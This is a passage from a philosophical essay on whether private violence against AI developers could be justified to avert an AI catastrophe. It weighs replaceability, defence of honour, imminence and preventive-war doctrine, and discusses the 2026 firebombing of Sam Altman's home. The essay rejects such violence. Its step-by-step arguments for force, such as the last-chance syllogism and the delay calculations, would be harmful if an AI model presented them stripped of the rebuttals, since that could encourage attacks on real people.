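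Events at OpenAI in November 2023 support him. After the board dismissed the chief executive, most of the staff threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and the board soon reinstated the chief executive.

Yudkowsky adds that partial success, such as shutting down 5 per cent of AI research, would only delay everyone's death slightly. He says the delay would be less than 5 per cent of the time left, because research doesn't speed up or slow down in proportion to the number of people doing it.

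One reader argued that a delay of a few months might be enough for governments to pass a global law or for researchers to learn how to control advanced AI. The reader was defending local efforts in general, but someone could make the same argument for violence. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's claim that partial measures are useless, because if a treaty and a dangerous machine are both three years away, a short delay could decide which comes first.

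How much this helps the case for violence depends on how long the delay would be. Suppose catastrophe is three years away and the speed of research varies with the square root of the number of researchers. Permanently losing 5 per cent of them would slow research by about 2.5 per cent and delay the catastrophe by about four weeks. If replacements arrived after three months, the delay would be about two days. If an extra year would raise the chance of preventing the catastrophe by 10 percentage points, two days would raise it by about 0.05 points.

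These assumptions could be wrong, and some people are harder to replace than others. But the value of a delay depends on how people use it, and violence could easily make them use it worse. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* predicts that frightened companies would cancel outside audits and treat employees who raise concerns as security risks. Politicians would cancel meetings with campaigners, and China's government would refuse to deal with a movement it associated with violence. Company leaders who feared for their lives might even develop AI faster. If these reactions reduced the chance of a good law or treaty by only a tenth of a percentage point, the harm would outweigh the gain from two extra days.

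The essay gives no data for these predictions. One reader doubted that the damage would spread so far, since violent environmental groups don't seem to have done much harm to mainstream ones. That may be true of a movement as large and familiar as environmentalism, but the campaign against dangerous AI is much smaller and newer, and many people might first hear of it through a report of an attack.

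Yudkowsky also argues that violence would help the other side because some supporters of rapid AI development taunt campaigners for not being violent, and he thinks they would never do so if they expected violence to slow AI down. These taunts are weak evidence, because the people who post them may not have thought about the consequences, and a reader pointed out that one of the posts Yudkowsky quoted was a joke.

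The replaceability argument also raises doubts about lawful means. If stopping one company achieves nothing, a lawsuit against one company, a state law or a researcher's resignation may achieve nothing either. Yudkowsky accepts this about local bans on data centres.

But lawful measures can spread in ways that violence can't. Legislators in one state can copy another state's law, and a national law can restrict chip exports to countries without similar rules. A government that has restricted its own companies also has something to offer in negotiations with other governments. In reply to the argument for delay, another reader observed that some local efforts help to build the coalition that a global agreement needs, while political violence hinders it. So replaceability is a reason to judge any local measure by whether it helps to bring about a wider one, and attacks make wider measures much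 harder to achieve.

### Resistance without hope

Someone might accept all this, decide that catastrophe is now certain, and want to resist anyway. One of Yudkowsky's readers asked how humanity could at least have an honourable death. Daniel Statman holds that a doomed man may fight back to defend his honour even if fighting won't save anyone, which seems to offer an answer.

The most persuasive case for this view, discussed in Bowen's *Necessity and Liability*, is that of a woman who can't stop the man who is raping her but can break his wrist. It is very hard to believe that she would be wrong to do so. Statman explains this by saying that an attacker also threatens his victim's honour, or equal moral standing, by treating her as an object. By resisting, he says, she tells the attacker, herself and anyone watching that she is not an object.

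Helen Frowe allows only moderate harm in defence of honour, because being treated as someone whom others may kill is not as bad as being killed. She thinks honour can be at stake in this way only during the attack. If the woman saw her attacker in a bar the next day, Frowe doubts that she could still break his wrist to defend her honour.

Bowen argues that these limits don't fit together. If the threat to the victim's honour exists only once the physical attack begins, then escaping protects her honour too, and a victim who can escape has no need to fight. If the attacker has already violated her honour, then fighting back restores it rather than defending it, and it is unclear why she may restore it today but not tomorrow. Bowen also denies that the insult is always less serious than the injury. A bigot who flicks a woman's ear because he despises her race barely hurts her, but the insult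 may be grave.

Bowen's most useful objection for AI is that if violence is supposed to express the victim's standing, we need to know why hurting someone is the best way to do that. Gandhi's followers affirmed their own standing by marching peacefully towards soldiers who beat them. Statman replies that nonviolence didn't protect Gandhi's honour, and that Gandhi had stopped caring about honour. Bowen answers that we should all stop caring about the kind of honour that requires us to hurt people. If a less harmful act would express the same thing, violence is unnecessary even for defending honour.

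Philosophers have suggested other purposes for hopeless resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Edmund Flanigan, who proposes that it is best understood as a fitting protest against the wrong, and William Bell, who proposes that it gives the aggressor what he deserves. Bell's proposal would be a strange reason for a private person to attack AI developers, since it would make the attack a punishment without a trial. Flanigan's is more attractive, but people can protest in many ways that injure nobody.

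People can express defiance at the end of the world by going on hunger strike, refusing to work for the companies, or sitting down in front of a door and waiting for the police to arrest them. Some of these acts are illegal, but all of them do far less harm than violence. A defender of violence could say that a march with a police permit is too tame to express such defiance, and may be right, but these other acts remain available. The woman in Bowen's example has none of these options while the man is attacking her, which is a large part of why her resistance seems justified.

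Frowe's limit would still rule out killing or maiming. Most AI developers also probably don't insult other people's standing in the way an attacker does, because the lives they may be putting at outrageous risk include their own and their children's. And if coverage resembled that in the newspapers Wasow studied, most people who heard of an attack would read about a violent crime and learn very little about what the attacker was protesting against.

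## Does rapid AI progress change the verdict?

Laws and treaties can take years, and people who fear AI may not have years. Someone could agree that lawful means would make force unnecessary if AI advanced slowly, and still argue that they will come too late. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. AI is advancing faster than governments can pass laws or negotiate treaties to control it.
2. Once somebody builds a system that humans can't control, nobody will be able to intervene.
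3. The last chance to prevent a catastrophe may therefore come well before the catastrophe is about to happen.
4. People may use force against a grave threat if waiting would cost them their last chance to stop it.
5. So private force against AI developers may be permissible now, although the harm may be years away and lawful means are still open.

The fourth step leaves out whether force would work and whether anything milder would. But the first three steps are close to what many people who work on AI believe.

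### How fast AI is moving

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote in a post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade" (quoted in Solnit 2026, *Yes They Want to Kill Us*). The best measurements of progress support his sense of how fast AI is advancing, but they don't show that he is right about the danger.

METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks.

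At METR's rate, time horizons double every 3.6 months, or grow about tenfold in a year. They would grow nearly sixfold in the about nine months between the signing of New York's RAISE Act and the date it takes effect, and roughly thirtyfold between the signing of the Illinois law and the start of its compulsory audits.

Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in *"It's Soon"* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. His co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65 per cent chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026).

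Recent experience suggests that outsiders would be wrong to discount these predictions as salesmanship. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace of progress, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Todd, who was more bullish than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

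It is hard to deny that AI is outpacing legislation, but much less clear when the last chance to prevent a catastrophe will come. METR's tasks are mostly about software, and a model that can finish a 27-hour programming job may still be easy to switch off. An AI might become uncontrollable before it has every human ability, or remain controllable even with all of them. Although Todd's results don't show when the dangerous moment will come, if there is one, they are a reason to think it may come sooner than most people expect.

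### Does the harm have to be imminent?

The last-chance argument fails under the criminal law of most American states because people may use force in self-defence only against a threat that is imminent, or about to happen. Allhoff (2019), in *Self-Defense Without Imminence*, argues for dropping this requirement. If force is the only way to stop an attack, a rule that makes the victim wait may leave her with no defence.

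The Model Penal Code, a model statute that several states have followed, requires force to be "immediately necessary" but does not require the harm to be imminent. Its drafters gave the example of an assailant who is about to leave to fetch reinforcements. The victim may disable him before he goes if she would have no hope against the whole group later.

The best-known example comes from the legal scholar Paul Robinson, and Ferzan discusses it at length in *Defending Imminence*. A kidnapper tells his captive that he will kill him in a week. Each morning, when the kidnapper brings food, the captive has a chance to kill him and escape. Robinson thinks it would be absurd to make the captive wait until the kidnapper is standing over him with a knife. On this view, imminence is only evidence of necessity, because an imminent threat usually leaves no other options and a distant one usually leaves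 some. Necessity is what matters when only one of them is present.

This dispute has had serious consequences for women who kill abusive partners. Judy Norman married at fourteen, and her husband beat her for about twenty years, forced her into prostitution and threatened to kill her. She left several times, but he found her and brought her back. One day her mother called the sheriff's department and nobody came, and that evening Norman killed him while he slept. A jury convicted her of voluntary manslaughter, and in State v. Norman (1989) the North Carolina Supreme Court held that she was not entitled to have the jury consider self-defence, because the harm was not imminent. *While Dangers Gather* argues that many courts apply the imminence requirement too rigidly in these cases, by looking only at the moment of the killing.

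Many people will feel that Robinson is right about the captive and that the court was wrong about Norman. If they are right, the fact that an AI catastrophe is years away can't by itself rule out force.

But accepting this view removes only one objection to private force, and it makes the necessity condition more important. The captive knows who will kill him and when. He has nobody to call, and killing the kidnapper will certainly free him. Norman had tried to leave, and her family had asked for help that didn't come. A private person who fears AI doesn't know who will cause a catastrophe, or whether anyone will, and has several years to seek help. Those years make it much harder to show that no milder option will work, though they don't guarantee that one will.

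### Imminence as the start of an attack

Ferzan agrees that the captive may kill his kidnapper, but for a different reason. Kidnapping is itself an attack that lasts as long as the victim is locked up, so the captive isn't acting early. She thinks the same is true of a woman whose husband has made it impossible for her to leave. These cases therefore don't show that anyone may use force against a person who has not yet begun to attack.

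On Ferzan's view, self-defence is a response to aggression, and imminence marks when aggression begins. To show that need alone doesn't justify force, she imagines a man having an affair with his friend's wife. The friend is jealous and much quicker with a gun. The man reasonably believes that the wife will confess sooner or later, and that by then he won't be able to defend himself. If need were enough, he would be allowed to kill his friend today, before the friend knew about the affair or wished him any harm.

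That would plainly be murder. Someone who thinks imminence is only evidence of necessity could reply that the friend has done nothing to make himself liable, so killing him is wrong even if it is necessary. This is a good reply, but anyone who makes it concedes that we need to ask what the other person has done as well as what the defender needs.

Applied to AI, Ferzan's view rules out most claims of defence. She distinguishes an impending attack from a threat in a looser sense, such as a country that owns nuclear weapons and might use them one day. A company whose future products may be dangerous seems to be a threat in the looser sense. Even if its developers bear some responsibility for the risk, that doesn't make their work an attack. On this view, anyone who used force against the company's staff would have to appeal to a lesser-evil justification, as the shipwrecked sailors in Dudley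 and Stephens did without success.

The best answer to Ferzan is that an attack can begin long before anyone is hurt. Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, imagines someone about to fire a painless ray gun that will kill its victim in ten years. The attack is imminent although the death is not. Perhaps a developer who starts training a dangerous model is likewise beginning an attack whose harm comes later.

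The comparison with the gunman would be fairly close if the developer knew that a particular training run would produce a system nobody could stop. But AI developers, unlike the gunman, don't mean to kill anyone. Training a model also doesn't usually settle what happens next, since a company can test it and shelve it, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. If AI reaches a stage at which training alone could cause a catastrophe, this second difference will disappear, and it will be very important for someone to have the legal power to stop the training.

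### How much risk must a defender accept?

Steinhoff also thinks imminence has independent weight, but on his account it determines how strict the necessity condition is. Someone facing an imminent attack gets a lenient standard, which requires her to choose the mildest of the means that would protect her best but not to accept any extra danger to spare her attacker. She may still be permitted to use force against a threat that isn't imminent, but under a stricter standard that German law calls justifying emergency. She then has to consider milder options even if they are somewhat less likely to work.

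Suppose a man shouts that he is going to kill you and points a gun at you. Steinhoff thinks you may shoot him even if a taser would have a 90 per cent chance of stopping him. Now suppose you learn that he has bought a gun and plans to murder you in two weeks. Killing him in his sleep would almost certainly save you, while locking him up until the police arrive would have a 90 per cent chance of saving you. Steinhoff thinks you should accept more risk in this case, though perhaps not as much as an extra 10 per cent. Steinhoff also thinks the man could permissibly fight back if he woke up and found you about to kill him.

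Steinhoff's reasons are mostly about avoiding mistakes. People often abandon a plan when they have weeks to think about it, but seldom once they have drawn a gun. A victim with two weeks to act can also make fine calculations that are impossible in seconds, and milder measures are more likely to work early on. If everyone could use the lenient standard against distant threats, innocent people would die because somebody had misjudged them, and people who feared a preventive attack might strike first.

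In another pair of cases, the harm is uncertain, as it is with AI. One man is about to fire a ten-chambered revolver, loaded with one bullet, at your head. Another man has a brain implant that keeps him alive, but if he ever intends a murder, even briefly, it has a one-in-ten chance of making him kill somebody a few weeks later. The implant beeps, showing that he has had such an intention. Steinhoff thinks you may kill the man with the revolver but not the man with the implant, although each creates a 10 per cent risk of one death.

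An AI catastrophe could kill everyone, so a 10 per cent risk of it is far worse than a 10 per cent risk of a murder. Steinhoff's stricter standard can take account of that, because it still requires weighing the harm prevented against the harm done. One of his reasons for the standard, that a would-be murderer may have second thoughts, also applies less well to AI companies, since a company with investors and a published plan is less likely to change course. But the danger of misjudging people is greater with AI, because even experts disagree about who is making things worse, and there are more options milder than force to consider.

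A person who expects a catastrophe in 2029 would therefore be less free to reject lawful means than someone held at gunpoint. He couldn't dismiss a campaign for emergency legislation just because he had good evidence that force was slightly more likely to succeed.

### Preventive war

Governments have used the last-chance argument to defend attacks on other countries. Lawyers distinguish a pre-emptive attack, which stops an enemy about to strike, from a preventive one, which stops a threat that might develop later.

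The usual test for a pre-emptive attack comes from a nineteenth-century dispute over the Caroline, a ship involved in helping rebels in Canada. British forces attacked Americans who were aiding them, and Britain claimed self-defence. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to Ferzan, some lawyers think the United Nations Charter forbids even attacks that meet this test and allows force only after an armed attack. Those who disagree generally accept Webster's test.

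George Fletcher, writing for FindLaw, applies the distinction to two Israeli attacks. In 1967 Egypt had massed troops on Israel's border and threatened to destroy the country, which Fletcher counts as an imminent attack. The Iraqi nuclear reactor that Israel bombed in 1981 was only a potential threat. The Security Council condemned the bombing unanimously, though its members gave different reasons.

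Private force to avert an AI catastrophe some years away would be preventive, and it would clearly fail Webster's test because people have had years to deliberate about AI and still have a choice of means.

In 2002 the George W. Bush administration argued that this test was out of date. It said terrorists and hostile states could hide weapons of mass destruction and use them without warning, so a country that waited until an attack was imminent would be too late. The United States invaded Iraq in March 2003, partly on this basis. Nobody found the stockpiles, and David Kay, the former chief inspector, said "we were all wrong" about them.

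Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States had satellites, spies and inspectors' reports, and it was still wrong about the most important fact, whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. One bad war doesn't prove that preventive force is always unjustified, but a private person trying to predict what a future AI system will do has much less evidence than the United States had.

Ferzan also observes that if need alone justified force, it would hardly matter that Iraq had no weapons, because the best time to stop a country from using them may be before it has any. With AI, if the last chance to prevent harm comes before anyone builds the dangerous system, it may also come before anyone gathers the chips or makes the discovery that the system depends on. Force could then seem permissible against people who are further and further from doing any harm.

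The philosopher David Luban worries that allowing preventive war would make war too routine. States choose allies and develop weapons all the time, and each choice could become a reason to attack. Allowing private preventive force would be worse, because there are many more people than states. Many people sincerely expect disaster from a vaccine, a power station or an election result, and they could all claim that their last chance to prevent it was about to pass.

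### Supreme emergency

Michael Walzer, who rejects preventive war, allows one exception to the ordinary limits on fighting. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argues that a political community may override even the rights of innocent people in a supreme emergency, when a danger is close and horrifying and the community has no other way to resist it. His main example is Britain's bombing of German cities early in the Second World War, when Britain had few other ways of fighting and a Nazi victory seemed near. Walzer thinks this justification had lapsed by the middle of 1942, although most of the bombing came later. Defenders of the later raids said they would shorten the war and save lives. In a passage Ferzan quotes, Walzer replies that recognising the rights of the people killed "puts a stop to such calculations".

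Human extinction is bad enough to create a supreme emergency if any disaster is, but Walzer also requires that the danger be close and that other means be exhausted. He thinks communities acting through their leaders may kill innocent people in such an emergency, but he doesn't think individuals may do so even to save themselves.

Critics find it odd for a community to have a permission that its members lack, since communities seem to matter only because of the people in them. Even if those critics are right and individuals can face supreme emergencies too, the other requirements still apply. As long as a government could stop a dangerous project without killing anyone, the situation would not be a supreme emergency in Walzer's sense.

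### What a shorter deadline changes

Urgency rules out some lawful means. Someone who expects a catastrophe within three years is right to stop counting on slow lawsuits or a treaty that would take ten years to negotiate.

A shorter deadline, like other reasons to lose hope in lawful means, is not evidence that force would work. If an attack on a developer would have achieved nothing when progress was slower, faster progress is no reason to expect it to achieve more.

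Violence against one company's staff would cause very little delay, because other people can replace them and, the faster AI advances, the sooner a rival reaches the same point. This is true even if, as a defender of force could argue, any delay matters more when time is short.

A short deadline also makes a backlash more damaging, so someone who believes that little time is left should be more afraid of causing one. If an attack discredits campaigners for six months, they lose a twentieth of the available time when the catastrophe is ten years away, but a quarter of it when the catastrophe is two years away. A movement that might recover from the violence of a few supporters if AI progress were slow may never get another chance to win people's trust if it is fast.

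It is also very hard to know when the last chance has come. Robinson's captive has a date, but the guesses of people who fear AI vary widely. Coxon wrote of the end of the decade, while Wynd Kaufmyn of Stop AI spoke of one to three years. Even Legg leaves a 35 per cent chance that minimal AGI won't arrive before 2028. Experts don't agree on any test result or other sign that would mark the last moment for intervention. Someone who acts on the earliest date will probably do so while lawful means still have time to work, but waiting to be sure may mean waiting too long.

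This is a dilemma for anyone who thinks force might be justified at the last moment, but much less of a problem for campaigners. Pressing for a law today makes sense whether the catastrophe is two years away or twenty, whereas violence would have to be well timed as well as effective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a judgement of necessity must allow for the possibility that the threat never materialises.

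Some lawful means are also very fast. The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw two models within hours, and a company can shelve a model as soon as its managers decide to. Officials may be unwilling to use such powers, but three years is a long time to persuade them.

### The case for emergency powers

The last-chance argument is right that we can't always wait until harm is imminent. Governments seldom do; they license drivers and inspect power stations before anything goes wrong. Fletcher thinks a division of labour between the state and individuals explains the imminence requirement. Individuals may use force only when danger is so close that the police can't step in. Ferzan replies that this is another argument from necessity, because it should also let a woman defend herself before an attack is imminent if the police have repeatedly failed her. Locke's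 permission to fight when there is no time to appeal raises the same difficulty. But neither Fletcher nor Locke gives a private person a reason to use force while the state still has time to act.

If AI is progressing as fast as METR's figures suggest, governments need powers they can use within days. A legislature could let an official halt a training run immediately for a limited period, and require a court to review the order within a week or two. It could also set a trigger in advance, such as a result in independent tests that would automatically suspend further training. This would help with the problem of recognising the last moment, because the legislature could debate the threshold calmly instead of leaving each frightened person to choose one.

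This would be difficult, partly because METR itself says the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure, so a company might pass the threshold before anyone noticed. Officials could also abuse an emergency power to punish a company they disliked. But a wrongful suspension does limited and mostly reversible damage. Anthropic, for instance, restored access to its models within three weeks.

The argument from urgency therefore strongly supports making law faster. People who accept it should probably spend less effort on slow lawsuits and more on emergency legislation, even if that legislation is cruder than they would like.

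### Inevitability and desperation

Researchers who study extremism worry about how people act when they feel time is running out. Abrams (2026), in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, writes that belief in a looming apocalypse can make people more willing to take risks and support extreme acts. The Islamic State used such beliefs to create urgency among its followers and to excuse its brutality, since ordinary moral rules seem not to apply at the end of the world. Abrams thinks warnings from AI companies' leaders may be worsening political violence against the industry.

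Enthusiasm about AI may also do harm. Experts told Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, that talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. Mauro Lubrano, who has written a book on anti-technology extremism, told The National (2025) that faster change could make this kind of extremism last longer than others have. He also told The Guardian that when authorities don't regulate, "people affected are going to take action", a warning repeated in AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence*.

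The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) cites research that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. An association doesn't show that the fear causes the support, and far more people tell pollsters they support violence than commit it. Abrams mentions a 2022 poll in which nearly 40 per cent of Americans said they were living in the end times. Almost none of them have attacked anyone, so apocalyptic belief can't explain much violence by itself.

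This research gives a person who has concluded that only force is left a reason to recheck his reasoning, because desperation tends to make extreme options look better than they are. He has even more reason to do so if he reached that conclusion soon after reading that everyone had run out of time. The research doesn't show that people who fear AI are wrong about it, since a true belief can drive someone to violence as easily as a false one.

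Abrams wants AI leaders to be open about the risks but to avoid "doomerism" and stick to facts. Some people sincerely believe the facts are frightening, and it would be wrong to ask them to pretend otherwise. The Lowy Institute is right to treat groups such as PauseAI and Stop AI as expressions of genuine public concern, not as extremists. But people can say the danger is urgent without saying that nothing lawful can stop it. Governments can still pass emergency laws and order companies to stop, so telling a frightened audience that it has no lawful options left is inaccurate and dangerous.

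## Is it inconsistent to fear extinction from AI and reject violence?

On 10 April 2026, someone firebombed the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. The attack injured nobody, according to Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026). Police arrested a 20-year-old man from Texas the same day. State prosecutors charged him with eight offences, including two counts of attempted murder, and he also faces two federal charges. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home* reports that he pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May and that a judge then ordered him jailed until trial. The judge said the man might be seriously mentally ill, but the court had to protect the public.

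At a hearing on 8 July, the court heard that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which lets some defendants receive treatment instead of standing trial. His lawyer was not seeking diversion at that stage, but said he had acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August on the charges, which were still unproven, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026).

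PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack on Altman's home. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, says in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* that the accused had apparently posted 34 messages on PauseAI's chat server, none explicitly calling for violence, but had no formal role in the group. Early reports described an incident two days later as a second attack on the home, but OpenAI said that the incident was unrelated and that nothing suggested anyone had targeted the house.

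Some critics responded to the condemnations by arguing that people who expect AI to kill everyone can't sincerely condemn violence against the people building it.

### The argument for inconsistency

Mowshowitz collected many versions of this reply. One critic told people who fear extinction to "have the courage of your convictions" or be quiet. Another said they were cowards if they really believed in the danger but were unwilling to be violent. A third thought violence against Altman was either completely insane or totally sensible, and that people who fear AI had to choose which. Others assumed that the condemnations of violence were public relations.

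We can set out the argument like this:

1. People who warn of extinction say that AI developers will probably kill everyone.
2. If someone will probably kill innocent people, it is permissible to use force to stop him.
3. So people who warn of extinction are committed to thinking that force against AI developers is permissible.
4. They say that such force is wrong.
5. So either they don't believe their warnings or they don't mean their condemnations.

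The second premise is false, though it sounds like common sense about self-defence. A woman who can escape a gunman by parachute may not shoot him, and nobody may injure a poisoner to defend a victim who can no longer be saved. The premise leaves out the conditions of success, necessity and proportionality, as well as the requirement that the person harmed be liable or that harming him be the lesser evil. Once we add these conditions, the third step doesn't follow. A person can be certain that AI will kill everyone if nobody stops it and still think that force would fail or that a treaty would work better.

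Beliefs are consistent if they could all be true together. Imagine a world in which AI will kill everyone unless governments stop it, attacks on developers make governments less likely to act, and peaceful campaigning makes them more likely to. Someone in that world who predicts extinction and condemns violence is right about both. This is enough to show that the two views are consistent, even if our world is different.

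People have feared a catastrophe and rejected violence before. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* gives the example of people in 1945 who thought nuclear weapons would spread until somebody used them. They built a coalition for international controls instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove they were worried, because violence would not have removed the incentives that made countries want the weapons.

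Yudkowsky also asks how sure a parent would have to be that a child had terminal cancer before killing puppies. No degree of certainty would be enough, since killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. One of his readers objected that puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas the head of an AI company has some influence on AI. The reader suggested comparing the attacker with someone who kills smokers to stop his daughter's cancer from coming back. That comparison is better because smoking causes cancer, yet the killings still obviously wouldn't help her.

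Another version of the argument concludes that nobody should say AI may cause extinction, because someone who believed it might turn violent. Yudkowsky points out that the risk of violence has no bearing on whether the warning is true. If fearing extinction committed people to violence, then people who think delaying AI causes deaths would have to favour violence against those campaigning for delay or admit that they were insincere. According to Mowshowitz, a few of them have threatened violence, but it would be absurd to accuse the rest of lying.

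The attack is also poor evidence of what a fear of extinction implies. San Francisco's district attorney said that the accused "understood what he believed his mission to be", and that there was no evidence of mental health problems, according to Courthouse News' *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO’s home*. His lawyers say he was psychotic, and if they are right, his actions are weak evidence of what follows from anyone's beliefs. If the district attorney is right, the accused may have reasoned as the critics do and left out the same conditions.

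A better test of sincerity is whether people will make sacrifices to act on their beliefs by permissible means. One critic mocked people who fear AI for paying a company $200 a month to use its models. That complaint is fairer because cancelling a subscription harms nobody, though one cancellation would hardly reduce the danger. Altman himself wrote after the attack that much of the criticism of his industry came from "sincere concern about the incredibly high stakes".

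People who give warnings should still choose their words carefully. Mowshowitz wants them to stop calling developers murderers or saying that the companies brought violence on themselves, but he defends saying that everyone will die if anyone builds superhuman AI. This distinction seems right, because the warning is a prediction, while calling developers murderers accuses them of the kind of guilt that would make them liable to serious harm. An angry listener who accepts that accusation may not ask whether force is necessary.

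### What the replies have in common, and where they differ

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute replied to the charge that talking about extinction incites violence: "High stakes don't transform bad strategies into good ones." This could mean that violence wouldn't work or that better strategies are available. Yudkowsky mainly argues that it wouldn't work, because even after a successful attack other people and companies would carry on, so it wouldn't save anyone. Mowshowitz agrees that violence is ineffective, but adds that it "would be immoral even if it were effective", and he allows no exceptions for private people.

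These replies, and the reply from necessity, agree about the world as it is. They come apart if we change the facts.

| Objection to force | Force would work, but lawful means would protect people well enough | Lawful means are hopeless, but so is force | Lawful means are hopeless, and force would work |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is futile | Doesn't apply | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| It is unnecessary | Applies | Applies | Doesn't apply |
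| It is always wrong | Applies | Applies | Applies |

Objecting to violence only because it would be futile is risky, because the wrongness of killing then depends on a forecast about the AI industry. Someone who became convinced that one person was irreplaceable would have no objection left to killing them. Yudkowsky doesn't accept that result. When he denied that he would favour terrorism if it worked, he linked to his essay *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*. It argues that people are very good at persuading themselves that a harmful act serves everyone's interests, so they should keep to certain rules even when breaking one seems justified.

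Mowshowitz thinks it unfair to demand that every condemnation of violence cover every imaginary case. He says nearly everyone already agrees that violence is immoral, so people stress the less obvious point that it won't work. This is a convincing defence of the people he is discussing. But one reader of Yudkowsky's essay noticed that long arguments about effectiveness make ordinary people nervous, because they suggest that the speaker has abandoned familiar morality. The reader proposed that ordinary rules exist partly so that people can trust one another, and that people would need that trust most at the end of the world.

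An absolute rule against private violence is the easiest of the three to follow. A frightened person who accepts it doesn't have to estimate the chances of a treaty or the effects of an attack, the estimates he is most likely to get wrong. But it is too strict as a moral principle, because taken literally it condemns the German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944. One of Mowshowitz's readers similarly complained that rebelling against a corrupt state requires violence.

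Necessity explains why the German officers were different. No court could restrain Hitler, no election could remove him, and anyone who campaigned openly against him could expect prison or death. But this explanation can't guarantee that private force would always be wrong. In the last column of the table, someone who objects to force would have to rely on proportionality, liability or the attacker's lack of authority. That limitation seems acceptable. Most people who treat the rule as absolute in practice probably do so because they think that almost nobody is ever in the situation described in the last column, and that many more people wrongly believe they are.

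### When people have no recourse

The most serious challenge to Yudkowsky came from a reader who agreed that predictable punishment is better than chaotic revenge but did not accept that only states can provide it. The reader argued that people will defend themselves "in the absence of recourse", and that most who do will be deranged and give confused arguments, because living without recourse does that to people. But the reader thought we should not expect or hope that sane people will hold back from acting against those who seem to be trying to kill everyone. Another reader asked what should happen when "the Law refuses to act", given how much money technology companies can spend on politics.

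Part of this is a prediction, and it may be correct. If governments ignore a danger that many people believe in, some of those people will probably become violent. That is a good reason for governments to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't show that the violence would be justified. We can also predict that some people will take revenge when a court acquits the man they blame for a death, and that doesn't show that the revenge is justified.

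The rest is a moral claim, and it is harder to answer because it is partly true. Nobody has to let himself be killed because the police won't come. If people had no recourse and force would protect them, the necessity condition wouldn't forbid it. But the reader's argument depends on the words "in the absence of recourse", and in the United States in 2026 people who fear AI have recourse. They have won audit requirements in one state and disclosure laws in several, and they can work for the next law. Corporate lobbying makes this harder, and campaigners should account for it when estimating how likely lawful means are to succeed. The wealth that funds the lobbying would also help companies replace staff and hire guards after an attack.

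One reader asked what to do if the law refuses to act. Another replied that governments regard AI as a military priority, so anyone who tried to stop it by force would eventually have to defeat the American and Chinese armed forces. Winning a vote in a legislature is difficult, but much easier than defeating those forces.

Yudkowsky says that lawful force, at its best, is force people can predict and avoid. A reader from Russia replied that some Russian laws are so broad that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish whomever they like. Under such a government, state force may be no more avoidable than a gangster's. This shows that the morality of state force depends on how a government uses its power. It also makes the claim that people have no lawful recourse much stronger in some countries than in others. Yet the reader recalled that Russian dissidents had rejected violence, because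 the regime was better at it than they were and the public would never have supported them.

### Does supporting airstrikes involve a double standard?

In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that governments enforcing a ban on advanced AI should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He has since said that if North Korea secretly built such a data centre and diplomacy failed, other countries should destroy it with conventional weapons, even though North Korea has nuclear ones. Critics have misquoted this as a call to use nuclear weapons or as encouragement for individuals to bomb data centres, and he rejects both readings.

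Yudkowsky's position is open to a serious objection even when it is stated accurately. An airstrike would probably kill technicians, guards and cleaners, who are far less responsible for the danger than the head of an AI company, and it could start a war. If he accepts those deaths and the risk of war to prevent extinction, it is hard to see how he can object in principle to someone who would harm fewer and guiltier people for the same purpose. One critic concluded that he rejects smaller acts of violence only because they are less effective.

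This objection applies most strongly to Mowshowitz's rule. He exempts force that states need to enforce the law, so he has to explain why violence that would be wrong even if it worked becomes permissible when a government commits it. The necessity condition avoids this problem because it applies the same standard to states and private people. The verdicts on their use of force may still differ, since they have different options.

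The most important difference between enforcing a ban by force and carrying out a private attack is what each could achieve. If nearly every country had stopped developing dangerous AI, destroying the last illegal site might prevent the catastrophe. A private attack when there is no ban leaves every other developer still working.

A public threat of force also harms nobody if everyone obeys it. Suppose that a strike would kill 50 people and there is a 2 per cent chance that someone will defy the ban. The expected toll of making the threat is then one death, and the people at risk can avoid it by not building the site. A private attacker usually gives his victim no such choice. If he announced his conditions in advance, others could do the same, and their demands could conflict. One person might threaten developers who continue, while another threatens anyone who delays a cure for cancer.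 This is the best reason to keep the list of people who may use force short, as Yudkowsky wants.

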